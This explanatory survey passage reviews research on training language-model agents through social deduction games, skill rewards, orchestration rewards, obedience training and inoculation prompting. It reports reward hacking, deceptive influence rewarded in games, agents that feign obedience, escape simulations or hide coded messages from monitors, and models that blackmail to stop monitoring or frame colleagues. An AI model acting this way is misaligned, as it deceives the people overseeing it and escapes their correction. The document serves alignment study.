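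| Game | Average over training | End of training | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Hitler | 0.61 | 0.63 | |
| Avalon | 0.25 | 0.39 | Started at 0.23 |
| Werewolf | – | 0.38 | Peaked at 0.88 |
| One Night Werewolf | 0.52 | Close to its starting value | |
| Spyfall | 0.40 | 0.50 | |
| Deception: Murder in Hong Kong | 0.48 | 0.50 | Peaked at 0.75 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewarding only wins and losses doesn't reliably teach agents social deduction. They regard Secret Hitler as the clearest success, but its average of 0.61 and final value of 0.63 show a high level more than an improvement. Avalon improved more. The peaks in Werewolf and Deception did not last and may be partly luck, since the curves are noisy.

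In Avalon, the good side tries to complete missions that hidden evil players can sabotage. If the evil side loses the missions, its Assassin can still win by naming Merlin, a good player with secret knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues kept the model in the same role throughout training, it improved clearly and steadily as the Assassin but remained erratic as Merlin, a Servant or a Minion. All four roles received only the reward for winning. The Assassin's result depends heavily on a single inference, Merlin's identity, so rewarding a win comes close to rewarding that skill directly.

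The trained Assassin also spoke less and less, often giving short replies of agreement during the missions and focusing on the final guess. It learned the part of social deduction required for its role and largely stopped doing the rest.

### Rewards for reading other players

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded two skills separately. They call the first social reading. The model reads part of a game's transcript and guesses the hidden roles, and the simulator, which knows the roles, scores the guess. These are the approximate scores early and late in training:

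| Model | Teams in Avalon | Werewolves in Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Placeholder | 0.29 → 0.38 |

Every completed run improved. When the researchers repeated the Werewolf task with four random seeds, the reward rose by 14.8 to 35.7 percentage points, and the answers did not consistently get longer.

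The DeepSeek entry for Avalon is missing, and the preprint describes the corresponding curve as a placeholder until a stable run finishes. In early runs, the reward had traded off finding evil players against accuracy on good ones, so the researchers switched to rewarding plain accuracy. But three players are good in a standard five-player game, so a model that called everybody good would be right 60% of the time without reading anything. Some of the starting scores in the table are close to that level, so the Avalon gains are more convincing where the final score is well above it, as with Qwen2.5-7B.

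Splitting the model's guesses by stage of the game gives better evidence that it learned to use what players say and do. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate as evidence accumulated, scoring 0.58 in Avalon's first mission, 0.48 in the second and 0.41 in the third. After training, the scores were 0.71, 0.85 and 0.80. Guessing from the usual proportion of good players would not produce that pattern, because the roles don't change between missions. In Werewolf, the improvement was also much larger on the second and third days than on the first.

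### Rewards for influencing other players

Zhang and colleagues measured the second skill, social influence, in two games. In One Night Werewolf, the model played the Minion, who knows which player is the werewolf and wins if the werewolf escapes. It picked an innocent player as its target during the discussion and earned reward when the others voted for that player rather than the werewolf. In Avalon, it made one public statement about a proposed team, and its reward depended on whether the others then voted the way it wanted.

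The preprint gives the following gains in per cent, apparently meaning percentage points:

| Model | Votes for the Minion's target | Werewolf side's wins | Team votes going the intended way in Avalon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +48.0 | +16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +16.5 | +21.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +5.8 | +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +6.1 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +4.1 | +10.6 |

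The Avalon result is the stronger evidence of influence. The other players voted once without the model's statement and again after reading it, so the researchers could see what the statement had changed. Running the vote twice makes the same comparison as Jaques and colleagues' formula. However, the Minion could score more easily by picking a target whom the others already suspected. Its side's extra wins show that it did something useful, but not whether it persuaded people to suspect someone or just chose a convenient scapegoat.

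A model can also become influential without being right. In a separate test without any training, Zhang and colleagues prompted models to play the good side in Werewolf. Qwen3-4B won 21% of its games with an ordinary prompt, 30% when told to keep track of hidden roles, 12% when told to plan how to influence others, and 34% when told to do both. The researchers suggest that a persuasive player with mistaken beliefs leads its own side into mistakes. Not every model did worse when told only to plan its influence, and the combined prompt raised GLM-4-9B's win rate by only three points.

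### Training a whole side at once

Zhang and colleagues finally combined the two rewards and trained one model to play every member of a side. The reward for a game τ was

$$R(\tau) = \lambda_{\text{read}} R_{\text{read}} + \lambda_{\text{inf}} R_{\text{inf}} + \lambda_{\text{aux}} R_{\text{aux}} - \lambda_{\text{fmt}} P_{\text{fmt}} - \lambda_{\text{leak}} P_{\text{leak}}$$

R_read and R_inf are the average scores for reading and influence. Because they are averages, an agent doesn't earn more just by talking more, as it could with the flat bonus for messages. P_fmt penalises invalid output, and P_leak penalises revealing secrets when the rules forbid it. R_aux rewards intermediate events such as voting out an opponent or protecting a teammate, but no term rewards winning.

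The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from about 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to 65–75% in Avalon. The nine-player model then played 100 games as the good side against each of nine other language models. Its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B. This is good evidence that the policy wasn't just exploiting one opponent.

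The result is weaker evidence that the reading and influence rewards caused the improvement. The good side wins Werewolf by voting out the werewolves, which R_aux rewards directly and R_inf rewards when other players follow the agent's lead. The combined reward therefore closely tracks progress toward winning, although Zhang and colleagues treat the win rate as a separate test because they didn't reward wins. The influence score is also easier to raise when the model plays a whole side, because many of the players who follow its lead are copies of itself, which can learn to agree with one another without becoming more persuasive.

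The experiment also changed both the reward and the players being trained. When only winning was rewarded, the runs trained a single player in mixed roles, while the runs with the combined reward trained a whole side. Zhang and colleagues say that training was unstable when they rewarded wins in preliminary runs of the newer set-up, but they give no figures for those runs. A matched comparison would train the whole side twice, once with each reward.

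The trained model also scored higher in blinded ratings of complete games, with an overall score of 2.52 on a five-point scale, against 1.43 for the untrained model. Its play did not become significantly more human-like. The preprint attributes the ratings to invited human participants, but it also mentions an evaluator model that overlapped with one of the opponents, which suggests that a language model supplied some of the ratings.

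### Why wins were enough for He and colleagues

He and colleagues cite this preprint and reach a more favourable conclusion about outcome rewards. Their main model's win rate on its three training games rose from 57% after imitation to 81%. A second run reached 81.4%, and ten runs with half as many games per update averaged 75.0%, with none below 72.5%. The same recipe added 32 percentage points for a smaller model and 21 for a larger one. Several differences in method could explain why their runs were so much steadier:

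| | Zhang and colleagues, rewarding wins | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Pretrained model | The model imitates turns from 292 games won by stronger models |
| Teammates in training | Fixed pretrained models | Frozen copies of the imitation-trained model |
| Opponents in training | Fixed pretrained models | One stronger model, Gemma-3-27B |
| Games that the update compares | Games with "the same or comparable" conditions | Eight playthroughs of exactly the same starting position |
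| What the result measures | One player's success during training | A whole team's success on 720 fixed starting positions |

The imitation stage gives the model a working knowledge of the games before it receives any reward. If a model rarely makes relevant arguments, the reward has little to reinforce. By the time rewards were introduced, He and colleagues' model had already learned to speak coherently and keep its secrets. In Chameleon, where citizens should avoid revealing a secret word, imitation alone cut the share of their speeches that named the word from 90% to 28%.

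Repeating the starting position makes the reward less noisy. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games as a werewolf and 10% as a villager. In a group that mixes the two roles, a werewolf win counts as a success and a villager loss as a failure, however well the agent played. If all eight games start from the same position, more of the difference in their results comes from the agent's own choices. *SPIRAL* subtracted the average result for each side for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues also compare games in groups, but their description does not rule out groups whose games start differently.

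The two papers also test their models differently. When one trained villager plays beside several untrained ones, its better vote may not change the result. He et al. put the trained model in every seat on the team, so better voting has several chances to affect the result. This difference, rather than the training, may explain part of the gap between the two papers.

He and colleagues call a result decided by a game's rules a sufficient signal for training social play. Their evidence supports this claim for a model that has already imitated stronger players. All of their reinforcement learning runs started from such a model, so it is unclear how much the imitation stage contributed to the later gains. Running Zhang and colleagues' games from the same starting point, with exact repeats, would help settle this.

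The comparison also reverses when the aim is a skill that transfers to other games. He and colleagues tested their agents on three new games and found modest gains. Zhang and colleagues tested their combined training against new opponents in the same game, so it is unknown whether its much larger gains carry over to other games. He and colleagues also tried training a whole team at once. Team training matched single-player training on the training games, at 80.3%, but stayed near 47% on the new ones, where the main run peaked at 54.4%.

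### Judges and belief tests

Outside games, there is often no simulator to supply the right answer, so most methods for training social skill use a language model to judge conversations. Two recent examples are Sotopia-RL (Yu et al., 2025) and SocialRL (Jianing Wang et al., 2026). According to He and colleagues, both convert the judge's opinion into a reward for each turn of a conversation. An agent can then learn which remarks helped, whereas a single reward at the end would give every remark the same credit.

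A judge can notice things that a game's rules don't cover. In one study, He and colleagues used judges to measure their models' behaviour, but not to train them. Training on wins raised the ratings for achieving goals but lowered those for believability by 0.8 to 1.6 points out of 10, depending on model size. Believability fell mainly because players copied one another's speeches, a habit that the reward for winning had reinforced. A reward for believability would have discouraged it.

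Once a judge's rating becomes the reward, though, agents learn whatever raises the rating. El and Zou's models invented product details because simulated readers liked them and couldn't check them. A judge of conversations can have similar weaknesses, such as a preference for confident or agreeable replies. Its ratings are most informative when the agent hasn't trained on them, so developers who use one judge's ratings as the reward would need another way to check the result.

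Belief-tracking tasks don't need a judge because their questions have known answers. In a classic false-belief task, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the ball to a box. The model must say where Sally will look for the ball, and a program can check whether it answers "the basket". Sarangi and Salam trained small language models on theory-of-mind tasks with checkable answers in 2026. According to He and colleagues, the models improved on tasks like those in training, but the gains did not carry over when the structure of the task changed.

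A shortcut would explain such a result. In every training version of the Sally story, "name the place where the object was before the character left" gives the right answer. A model that learns this rule earns full reward without representing anybody's beliefs, but it fails when Sally watches the move through a window. Hidden-role games make such a rule harder to find because the evidence comes from other players' varied conversation, but they don't remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues' models always had to infer the same few kinds of role.

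### A temporary reward in Kimi K2.5

Developers of large commercial models also use skill rewards. Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, can split a task among up to 100 sub-agents that work in parallel. Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, describe how they trained the orchestrator, the agent that creates the sub-agents and divides the work. Its reward was

$$r = \lambda_1 \, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 \, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

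The last term scores the solution to the task. With that term alone, the orchestrator could settle into doing everything itself, which the Kimi Team call serial collapse. An orchestrator that is bad at delegating gets worse results when it tries, so it never gets the practice it needs. The first term therefore rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents.

That reward can encourage behavior similar to chatter. An orchestrator can create many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task, a form of reward hacking that the Kimi Team call spurious parallelism. The second term discourages this by rewarding the share of subtasks that sub-agents complete. This helps if the pointless subtasks fail, but both extra terms still reward them if they are easy to finish.

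The Kimi Team therefore reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only the quality of the solution was rewarded. Kimi called this "staged reward shaping" in its announcement of the model. The reward for creating sub-agents was a temporary means of training the orchestrator, used until it had learned enough for delegation to improve its results.

To encourage good delegation, the team relied partly on a time limit that counted the steps on the longest branch of the work rather than the total. If the orchestrator takes one step and then starts three sub-agents that need 4, 6 and 10 steps, the count is 1 + 10 = 11. Adding ten idle sub-agents leaves it at 11, but splitting the 10-step job into two parallel halves of 5 steps lowers it to 1 + 6 = 7, because the 6-step job is now the longest. Under a tight limit, an orchestrator has to delegate well to finish at all.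 The team also chose training tasks that were hard to finish one step at a time, without telling the model to work in parallel. As with Ngo's foragers, both measures make the skill useful without rewarding it.

The sub-agents did not learn during this training. The Kimi Team froze them because the correctness of the final answer doesn't show which sub-agents did their part. Freezing them also prevents the problem in ReMA, where an agent that shared a reward with its partner learned to contribute almost nothing.

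Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. In broad search tasks, the finished system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its F1 score, which combines accuracy and completeness, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show what the temporary rewards contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that the public material lacks the detail and component-by-component tests needed to reproduce the method. The survey also describes the first term as a reward for genuine speed-up, whereas the Kimi Team describe it as a reward for creating sub-agents, which is much easier to game.

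Phasing out a reward gives a weaker guarantee than potential-based shaping. The final stage of training favours the intended behaviour, but habits from earlier stages can survive if nothing in that stage discourages them. Suppose the orchestrator has learned to create ten sub-agents when three would do. If the other seven don't delay the work or worsen the answer, neither the time limit nor the reward for the solution discourages the habit. A penalty for each sub-agent would remove it, but too large a penalty could bring back serial collapse.

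*Parason* (2026), a method for training a model to reason along parallel branches, gives wrong answers a negative base reward and right answers a positive one, and caps the bonus for speed. This is meant to keep correctness the main signal throughout training, so there is less need to remove bonuses later.

### What agents may learn to want from a skill reward

An agent can learn faster from a skill reward because the reward comes closer to the behaviour it is meant to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues' models improved more consistently at guessing roles than at winning, and the Kimi Team needed extra rewards to get an orchestrator to try delegating. But a skill reward replaces one proxy with another. Wins served as a proxy for social skill because they were easy to count, and votes moved and sub-agents created are also easy to count.

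The new proxy can also become the agent's goal. An agent rewarded only for winning has reason to influence others when that helps it win. If it is also rewarded for influence, training reinforces influence even where it makes no difference to the game. Zhang and colleagues went further and rewarded the Minion directly for turning suspicion on an innocent player. A reward for winning also encourages such deception, as the hidden players in He and colleagues' experiment showed, but only as far as it helps the agent win.

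Rewards for reading others seem safer in this respect. A player's hidden role is fixed before the discussion starts, so an agent can improve its guess only by finding better evidence, for example by asking revealing questions, or by using the evidence better. An agent rewarded for predicting what others will do next, however, can make its prediction come true. If it predicts that everyone will vote for Donald, it can raise its score by talking them into it, so the reward also trains it to influence others.

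Zhang and colleagues propose scoring a social agent on whether it understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves a good collective purpose. They warn that rewarding only the second could produce effective but misaligned influence, that rewarding agreement may teach conformity, and that an agent rewarded for completing a task may dominate the discussion or hide its uncertainty. Whether the effect serves a good purpose is the hardest of the three to score automatically. In a game, the winning condition can stand in for the collective purpose, but outside games somebody has to decide what a good outcome is, and developers first turned to proxies because that is difficult.

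An experimenter could test whether an influence reward has made influence a goal by putting influence and winning in conflict. Suppose a trained player privately learns, late in a game, that its accusation was wrong and that the group is about to act on it. A player that wants to win should withdraw the accusation, while one that wants to move votes should let it stand. The test would need to include players rewarded only for winning as a comparison, since a player might also stay quiet because it never learned to retract an accusation publicly.

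## Changing the training setting to shape goals

Skill rewards are meant to improve agents' abilities. Developers who care more about agents' goals can change other parts of training. The simplest change is to make each agent's reward depend partly on how well the others do.

### Rewards that include other agents' rewards

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for cooperating together, 1 each for defecting together and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Suppose that an agent's reward is its own payoff plus w times the other player's:

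| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 + w |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 + 3w > 5, which means w > 2/3. Against a defector, it is better if 5w > 1 + w, which means w > 1/4. Once w exceeds 2/3, cooperation is the agent's best choice whatever the other player does.

With weights between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. At w = 0.5, for example, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 and cooperating earns 4.5, but against a defector, cooperating earns 2.5 and defecting earns 1.5. Two agents that give some weight to each other's rewards could therefore settle into a pattern where one always cooperates and the other always defects.

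Researchers tried several rewards of this kind on agents trained from scratch. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas*, made agents dislike unequal results. With N players, agent i's reward was

$$r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(e_i - e_j, 0)$$

where e is a player's recent points. The α term penalises an agent for being behind, and the β term penalises it for being ahead. In Cleanup, a dislike of being ahead led agents to do more of the cleaning. In Harvest, a dislike of being behind helped, because agents with it punished players who took too many apples. That second drive is a long way from goodwill, since an agent can satisfy it by making others worse off.

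In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target ratio between the others' average reward and its own. Psychologists call such a preference a social value orientation. Agents trained in groups with varied targets learned more general policies than agents trained in uniform groups.

### Moral rewards for language models

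Tennant and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models. According to *MoralReason* (2025), they trained models on simple games with several reward functions, some utilitarian and some deontological (based on rules about which acts are wrong).

The two kinds of reward can produce quite different players. An agent with a utilitarian reward that adds up both players' payoffs (w = 1 above) keeps cooperating with a player that always defects, and over ten rounds it collects 0 points while the other player collects 50. A rule-based reward might instead subtract a penalty for defecting against somebody who has just cooperated. With these payoffs, any penalty above 2 makes cooperating with a cooperator the better move, and the agent can still defect against a defector without penalty. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) summarises earlier studies as showing that ethical constraints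 can encourage cooperation but may leave models more open to exploitation by self-interested opponents.

Lu, Chen and Hansen used no reward at all in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025). They calculated the best choices for two kinds of player in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, where one player moves first, and fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate them. One kind cared only about its own payoff. The other followed *homo moralis*, a model from behavioural economics in which a player also asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Its utility for playing x against y is usually written

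$$(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x, y) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x)$$

where π is the player's own payoff and κ is between 0 and 1. In the simultaneous game above, cooperating beats defecting against a cooperator if κ > 1/2 and against a defector if κ > 1/3. Lu and colleagues assumed the same beliefs for both kinds of player, so any difference in the training examples came from their preferences.

None of these results is strong evidence about goals. Tennant and colleagues found that their models applied their training to similar games, but *MoralReason* argues that this hardly proves generalisation, because the test games were very close to the training games and the training was long. A model could have learned to weigh the other player's payoff, or only to pick the move that usually benefits both players. Testing it on a game in which the familiar "cooperative" move hurts the other player would distinguish these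 two possibilities.

Ngo expects rewards that depend on other agents' rewards to be a much easier way to produce cooperation than changes to the environment. He worries that agents trained this way might still learn to want resources, because resources help them to benefit others as well as themselves. Sharing rewards can increase that incentive. Suppose a tool brings a forager two extra items of food and lets it supply two more to each of three partners. The tool is worth 2 to a selfish forager and 8 to one that values each partner's reward as much as its own (w = 1). Agents also still earn reward for beating somebody unless training is purely cooperative.

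### Changing who meets whom

Ngo's standard example of changing the setting instead of the reward comes from the evolution of altruism. In a model by the biologists Fletcher and Doebeli, altruism spreads when cooperators meet one another more often than chance would predict. The Prisoner's Dilemma above shows how this works. Suppose each agent meets its own kind with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of a population in which a share x cooperate. The average payoffs are

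$$\text{cooperators: } 3r + 3(1-r)x \qquad\qquad \text{defectors: } 1 + 4(1-r)x$$

Cooperators do better than defectors when 3r – 1 > (1 – r)x. When cooperators are rare, this requires r > 1/3, and when r > 1/2 it holds for any mixture. The thresholds for κ are the same, because asking "what if the other player did the same?" amounts to imagining a match with one's own kind. Here, though, nobody has changed the payoffs or told the agents to care about each other.

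Ngo lists several ways human cooperators find one another: recognising relatives, watching how others behave, costly signals of good intentions, gossip, and the freedom to choose partners. Wang and colleagues' agents evolved generous drives under a similar matching rule. Ngo treats such changes to the training setting as aids to intuition and doesn't think they are robust enough to make AGI safe. He wants agents that care only about fulfilling other agents' goals and have no goals of their own.

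### Training for obedience

His most direct proposal, in *Multi-agent safety*, is to put humans or their avatars into the virtual world, have them give instructions, and attach a large reward to obeying and a large penalty to disobeying. The instructions should often oppose what the agents already want. Suppose obeying earns 10 points, disobeying loses 10, and a forager that wants only resources obeys only the instructions that bring it some. If 5 of 100 instructions go against its interests, it scores 900, while an obedient agent scores 1,000. If 50 do, it scores 0, and training puts much more pressure on it to change.

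The instructions needn't resemble anything people would want in real life. Ngo suggests that including orders that would be plainly bad outside the simulation may help agents put following instructions above every other motive. But an agent that obeys any order is only as safe as whoever gives the orders. He also wants the commands to come clearly and directly from humans, hoping that agents will find obedience easier to grasp than early humans would have found genetic fitness.

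A follow-up post from September 2020 describes a setup that makes obedience useful without a special reward for it:

1. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task that it can't carry out alone.
2. A worker shares the planner's reward but never sees the instructions. It gets only short commands and feedback from the planner.
3. The task changes within an episode, so the worker has to keep listening.
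4. Each worker trains with many planners on a very wide range of tasks, so that it doesn't learn the habits of one planner.

The range of tasks strongly affects whether a worker learns to listen to the planner. If there are eight equally likely tasks, a worker that ignores the planner and guesses will attempt the right one 12.5% of the time. If the task is to gather food in 90% of episodes, a worker that always gathers food will be right 90% of the time and gain little by listening. It may also learn to value food itself. Ngo hopes that for every unwanted goal a worker might learn, there is some environment where pursuing that goal works less well than listening. The regret-based adversary of Abdel Sadek and colleagues automatically searches for situations of this kind.

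Ngo also suggests some ways to favour obedience that are more speculative. One is specialisation, in which the planner can see most of the environment and the worker can't. A worker that saw everything the planner saw and more would sometimes get more reward by overriding the planner. Another is to have agents learn most of what they know from one another, for instance through a permanent record that they can all read and write. A third is to set tasks that need large-scale coordination, where acting alone rarely helps and other agents might learn to detect and punish disobedience.

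However, specialisation makes it hard to tell what the worker has learned to value. Suppose the planner's commands are right 95% of the time and the worker's own guesses 60%. A worker that values obedience will follow the commands, and so will one that values the shared reward and treats the planner as its best source of information. If the worker's guesses later become right 99% of the time, the first will still obey, but the second will start to override the planner. Hiding information from the worker makes obedience the better strategy, but it also removes the situations in which these two workers would behave differently. The difference would matter most to developers once an AI system knew more than the people instructing it.

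### Objections to obedience training

In discussing Ngo's approach, Hubinger (2020) warned in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that rewarding agents for following instructions could produce agents that follow them only because they expect to gain resources. A commenter on *Multi-agent safety* pointed out that this is the CEO problem again, since an agent that already wants resources only has to infer that obedience will help it get them.

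Ngo replied that he hoped timing would make a large difference. Fine-tuning an agent to be a CEO might start when training is 99% complete and the agent's motives are well established, while training it to follow instructions could start at 20%. He thought 99% was probably an underestimate, since the last 10,000 years of civilisation are far less than 1% of the time since the first mammals. It is also much easier to write instructions that oppose an agent's motives than to design a CEO's job that opposes them. He still agreed that the problem was a concern.

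Starting early should help if the agent hasn't yet formed a competing goal. Opposing instructions help less once the agent has such a goal and can plan around the instructions. An agent that obeys because disobedient agents get removed would follow all 100 instructions in the example above and score 1,000. Another commenter described how such an agent could leave the simulation, no longer fear removal, and stop obeying.

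Hubinger's version of the proposal adds a step in which people check the trained network for deception or other dangerous behaviour before anyone uses the agent. He thought such checks could plausibly catch an agent that had learned a simple proxy, but probably not one that was actively trying to fool the people checking it. He expected developers would need to build the checks into training itself to prevent deception.

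Agents might also learn to obey one another but not people. Hubinger compared this with how humans might treat aliens very unlike themselves, and Ngo raised the same concern about his own proposals. Rivals could also gain by imitating the voice of authority, for example by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Agents would then learn to distrust any instruction that didn't match the exact form they were used to, possibly including ordinary requests from people.

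Ngo proposes training agents in many different domains. A few would include real people, but only for a small part of training because their time is expensive. He would then put the agents into new environments with AIs they had never met and test whether they cooperated, especially whether some followed others' commands. Agents loyal only to other AIs could still pass this test. The agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated readily with one another, against their developer's rules.

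The planner and worker might also stop using ordinary language. A commenter on the follow-up post suggested using a language model to penalise messages that didn't look like English, but noted that the planner could still hide a code in the first letter of each word.

Finally, agents may obey the letter of a command but not its spirit. If agents are told to jump and a program rewards them for how long they stay off the ground, they may learn to leap off cliffs. Ngo said he meant obedience to the spirit of an instruction. But then somebody has to score whether an agent respected the spirit, and proxy rewards were appealing because they avoided such judgements.

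### From competition to simpler training

Ngo's other main proposal concerns the order of training. He ranks four kinds, from safest to most dangerous:

1. training a language model to answer questions;
2. training an agent on limited tasks such as games;
3. training an agent on general tasks in large simulations over long periods;
4. training agents in competition with one another.

He thinks the ranking also runs from the hardest route to AGI to the easiest. Competition provides an autocurriculum, but it may teach agents deception, manipulation or aggression. He suggests starting with competition and moving the agent step by step to the safer settings as its ability grows.

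The plan depends on two hypotheses. The first is that the safer kinds of training are difficult mainly at the start. A capable agent explores better, so it can learn from rewards that a beginner would almost never reach, and developers can make questions about language almost as difficult as they like. The second is that the agent doesn't keep its competitive motives. Ngo was very uncertain about this, and it is in tension with his argument that motives reinforced over a long period survive fine-tuning. The later stages would have to be long enough to change those motives, or developers would have to find and remove the part of the network responsible for pursuing goals before continuing training, which nobody can yet do reliably.

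Commenters also doubted that the options ranked safest were safe. They argued that a question-answering system needs a model of human psychology and some way of working towards an aim to suggest a good advertising slogan. Ngo replied that he could still imagine an AI much more intelligent than people but much less inclined to pursue goals.

Developers of language models have mostly gone the other way, from text to games and agentic tasks, as Ngo himself noted in 2020. No published experiment seems to have tested any of his proposals as he described them, though some have covered a part:

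| Proposal | Closest experiment | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that oppose the agent's motives | Developers routinely train language models to follow instructions | Whether this overrides motives learned in competition |
| Planner and worker | ReMA trained both on a shared reward, and the worker stopped contributing | Whether a worker obeys new planners when the planner can't do the task alone |
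| Learning from others | DeepMind's agent learned to follow an expert bot, and then followed a bad one | Whether agents can learn whom to follow |
| Competition first, simpler tasks later | Baker and colleagues retrained hide-and-seek agents on five simpler tasks | Whether competitive motives survive the change |

### Inoculation prompting

Researchers have tested another change to the training setting, called inoculation prompting, much more thoroughly. The developer keeps the reward or the training examples the same but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Code that cheats on a test is a sign of dishonesty if the user wanted working code, but it follows the user's instructions if the prompt said to pass the test by any means. Developers hope the model learns to follow such instructions rather than to cheat in general. They remove the instruction when the model is in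 use.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole.

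A toy policy like the forager's shows how this could work. Suppose a model cheats with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_g + w_i x)}}$$

where $w_g$ is a general tendency to cheat, and x is 1 if the prompt asks for cheating and 0 if it doesn't. Let $w_g$ start at –2.2, so that the model cheats 10% of the time without the instruction, and let training reward cheating until p reaches 98%, which takes a total weight of 3.9.

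| Instruction in training | Cheating before training, with that prompt | $w_g$ after training | Cheating afterwards, with no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3.9 | 98% |
| Weak ($w_i$ starts at 3.6) | 80% | –0.95 | 28% |
| Strong ($w_i$ starts at 5.1) | 95% | –1.7 | 15% |

When an instruction is present, the total weight starts closer to 3.9, and each of the two weights makes up half of the remaining increase. The general tendency therefore grows much less, even though the reward was the same in every row.

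The toy policy also predicts that prompts that bring out more of the behaviour beforehand will inoculate better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, found this pattern. They fine-tuned small models on four kinds of flawed data, and these were the correlations between how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour and how well it inoculated against it:

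| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Code written only to pass the visible test | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Harassment in replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |
| Relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |

The method can be sensitive to wording. Telling Gemma to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct worked, but "respond as if" worked much less well. Preliminary experiments suggested that inoculation weakens with longer training, as it would in the toy policy if training pushed the total weight beyond 3.9. Inoculation also made two of the six models tested more likely to misbehave when asked.

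### Inoculation under reinforcement learning

Both of those papers trained models to imitate fixed examples. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested the method with reinforcement learning, which is closer to how agents learn from games. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The model could earn reward by quitting before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into its code, and the prompt hinted at these tricks. For the inoculated runs, they added a statement such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

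They then scored each model for misbehaviour in other settings. The score averaged ten measures, including how often a model used blackmail to stop a monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague for breaking the law. Without inoculation, the five runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated models also learned to cheat, but they scored very similarly to models that had never learned it. What the prompt said about the tricks therefore affected how models rewarded for using them behaved elsewhere.

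Other results are less consistent. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time while the training instruction was present and almost never after it was removed. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, found much less misbehaviour to prevent in open models. Even the four worst models trained with hints in the prompt misbehaved only 4.0% to 6.4% of the time on average. A commenter on their post noted that average misbehaviour was highest with the prompt that asked the model to hack, the opposite of what inoculation should do. One of the researchers agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw conclusions.

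Inoculation may also hide a tendency without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models that learned to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They still misbehaved under various other system prompts, including harmless ones. Tan and colleagues likewise found that "You write insecure code" could bring out broad misbehaviour, though they had never used that prompt in training. In the toy policy, a new prompt that partly resembles the training instruction might switch on part of $w_i$, which a test with only ordinary prompts would miss.

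Asking a model to cheat has another side effect: it makes the model cheat more during training. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues address this with a variant in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. They generate answers with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then train the model as though the prompts had permitted it. They report that this kept models from learning four kinds of bad behaviour, including flattery and overwriting the code that evaluated them.

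Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance, which is relevant to Ngo's hope about starting early. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe hacking favourably and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to hack, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without them.

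The same approach did work for a new association. After training on about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to hack gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a link between two traits more easily than they can break one the model already has, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested one model in one environment, with far less text than a developer could use. Still, what a model said about a behaviour before training poorly predicted what it learned from being rewarded for it.

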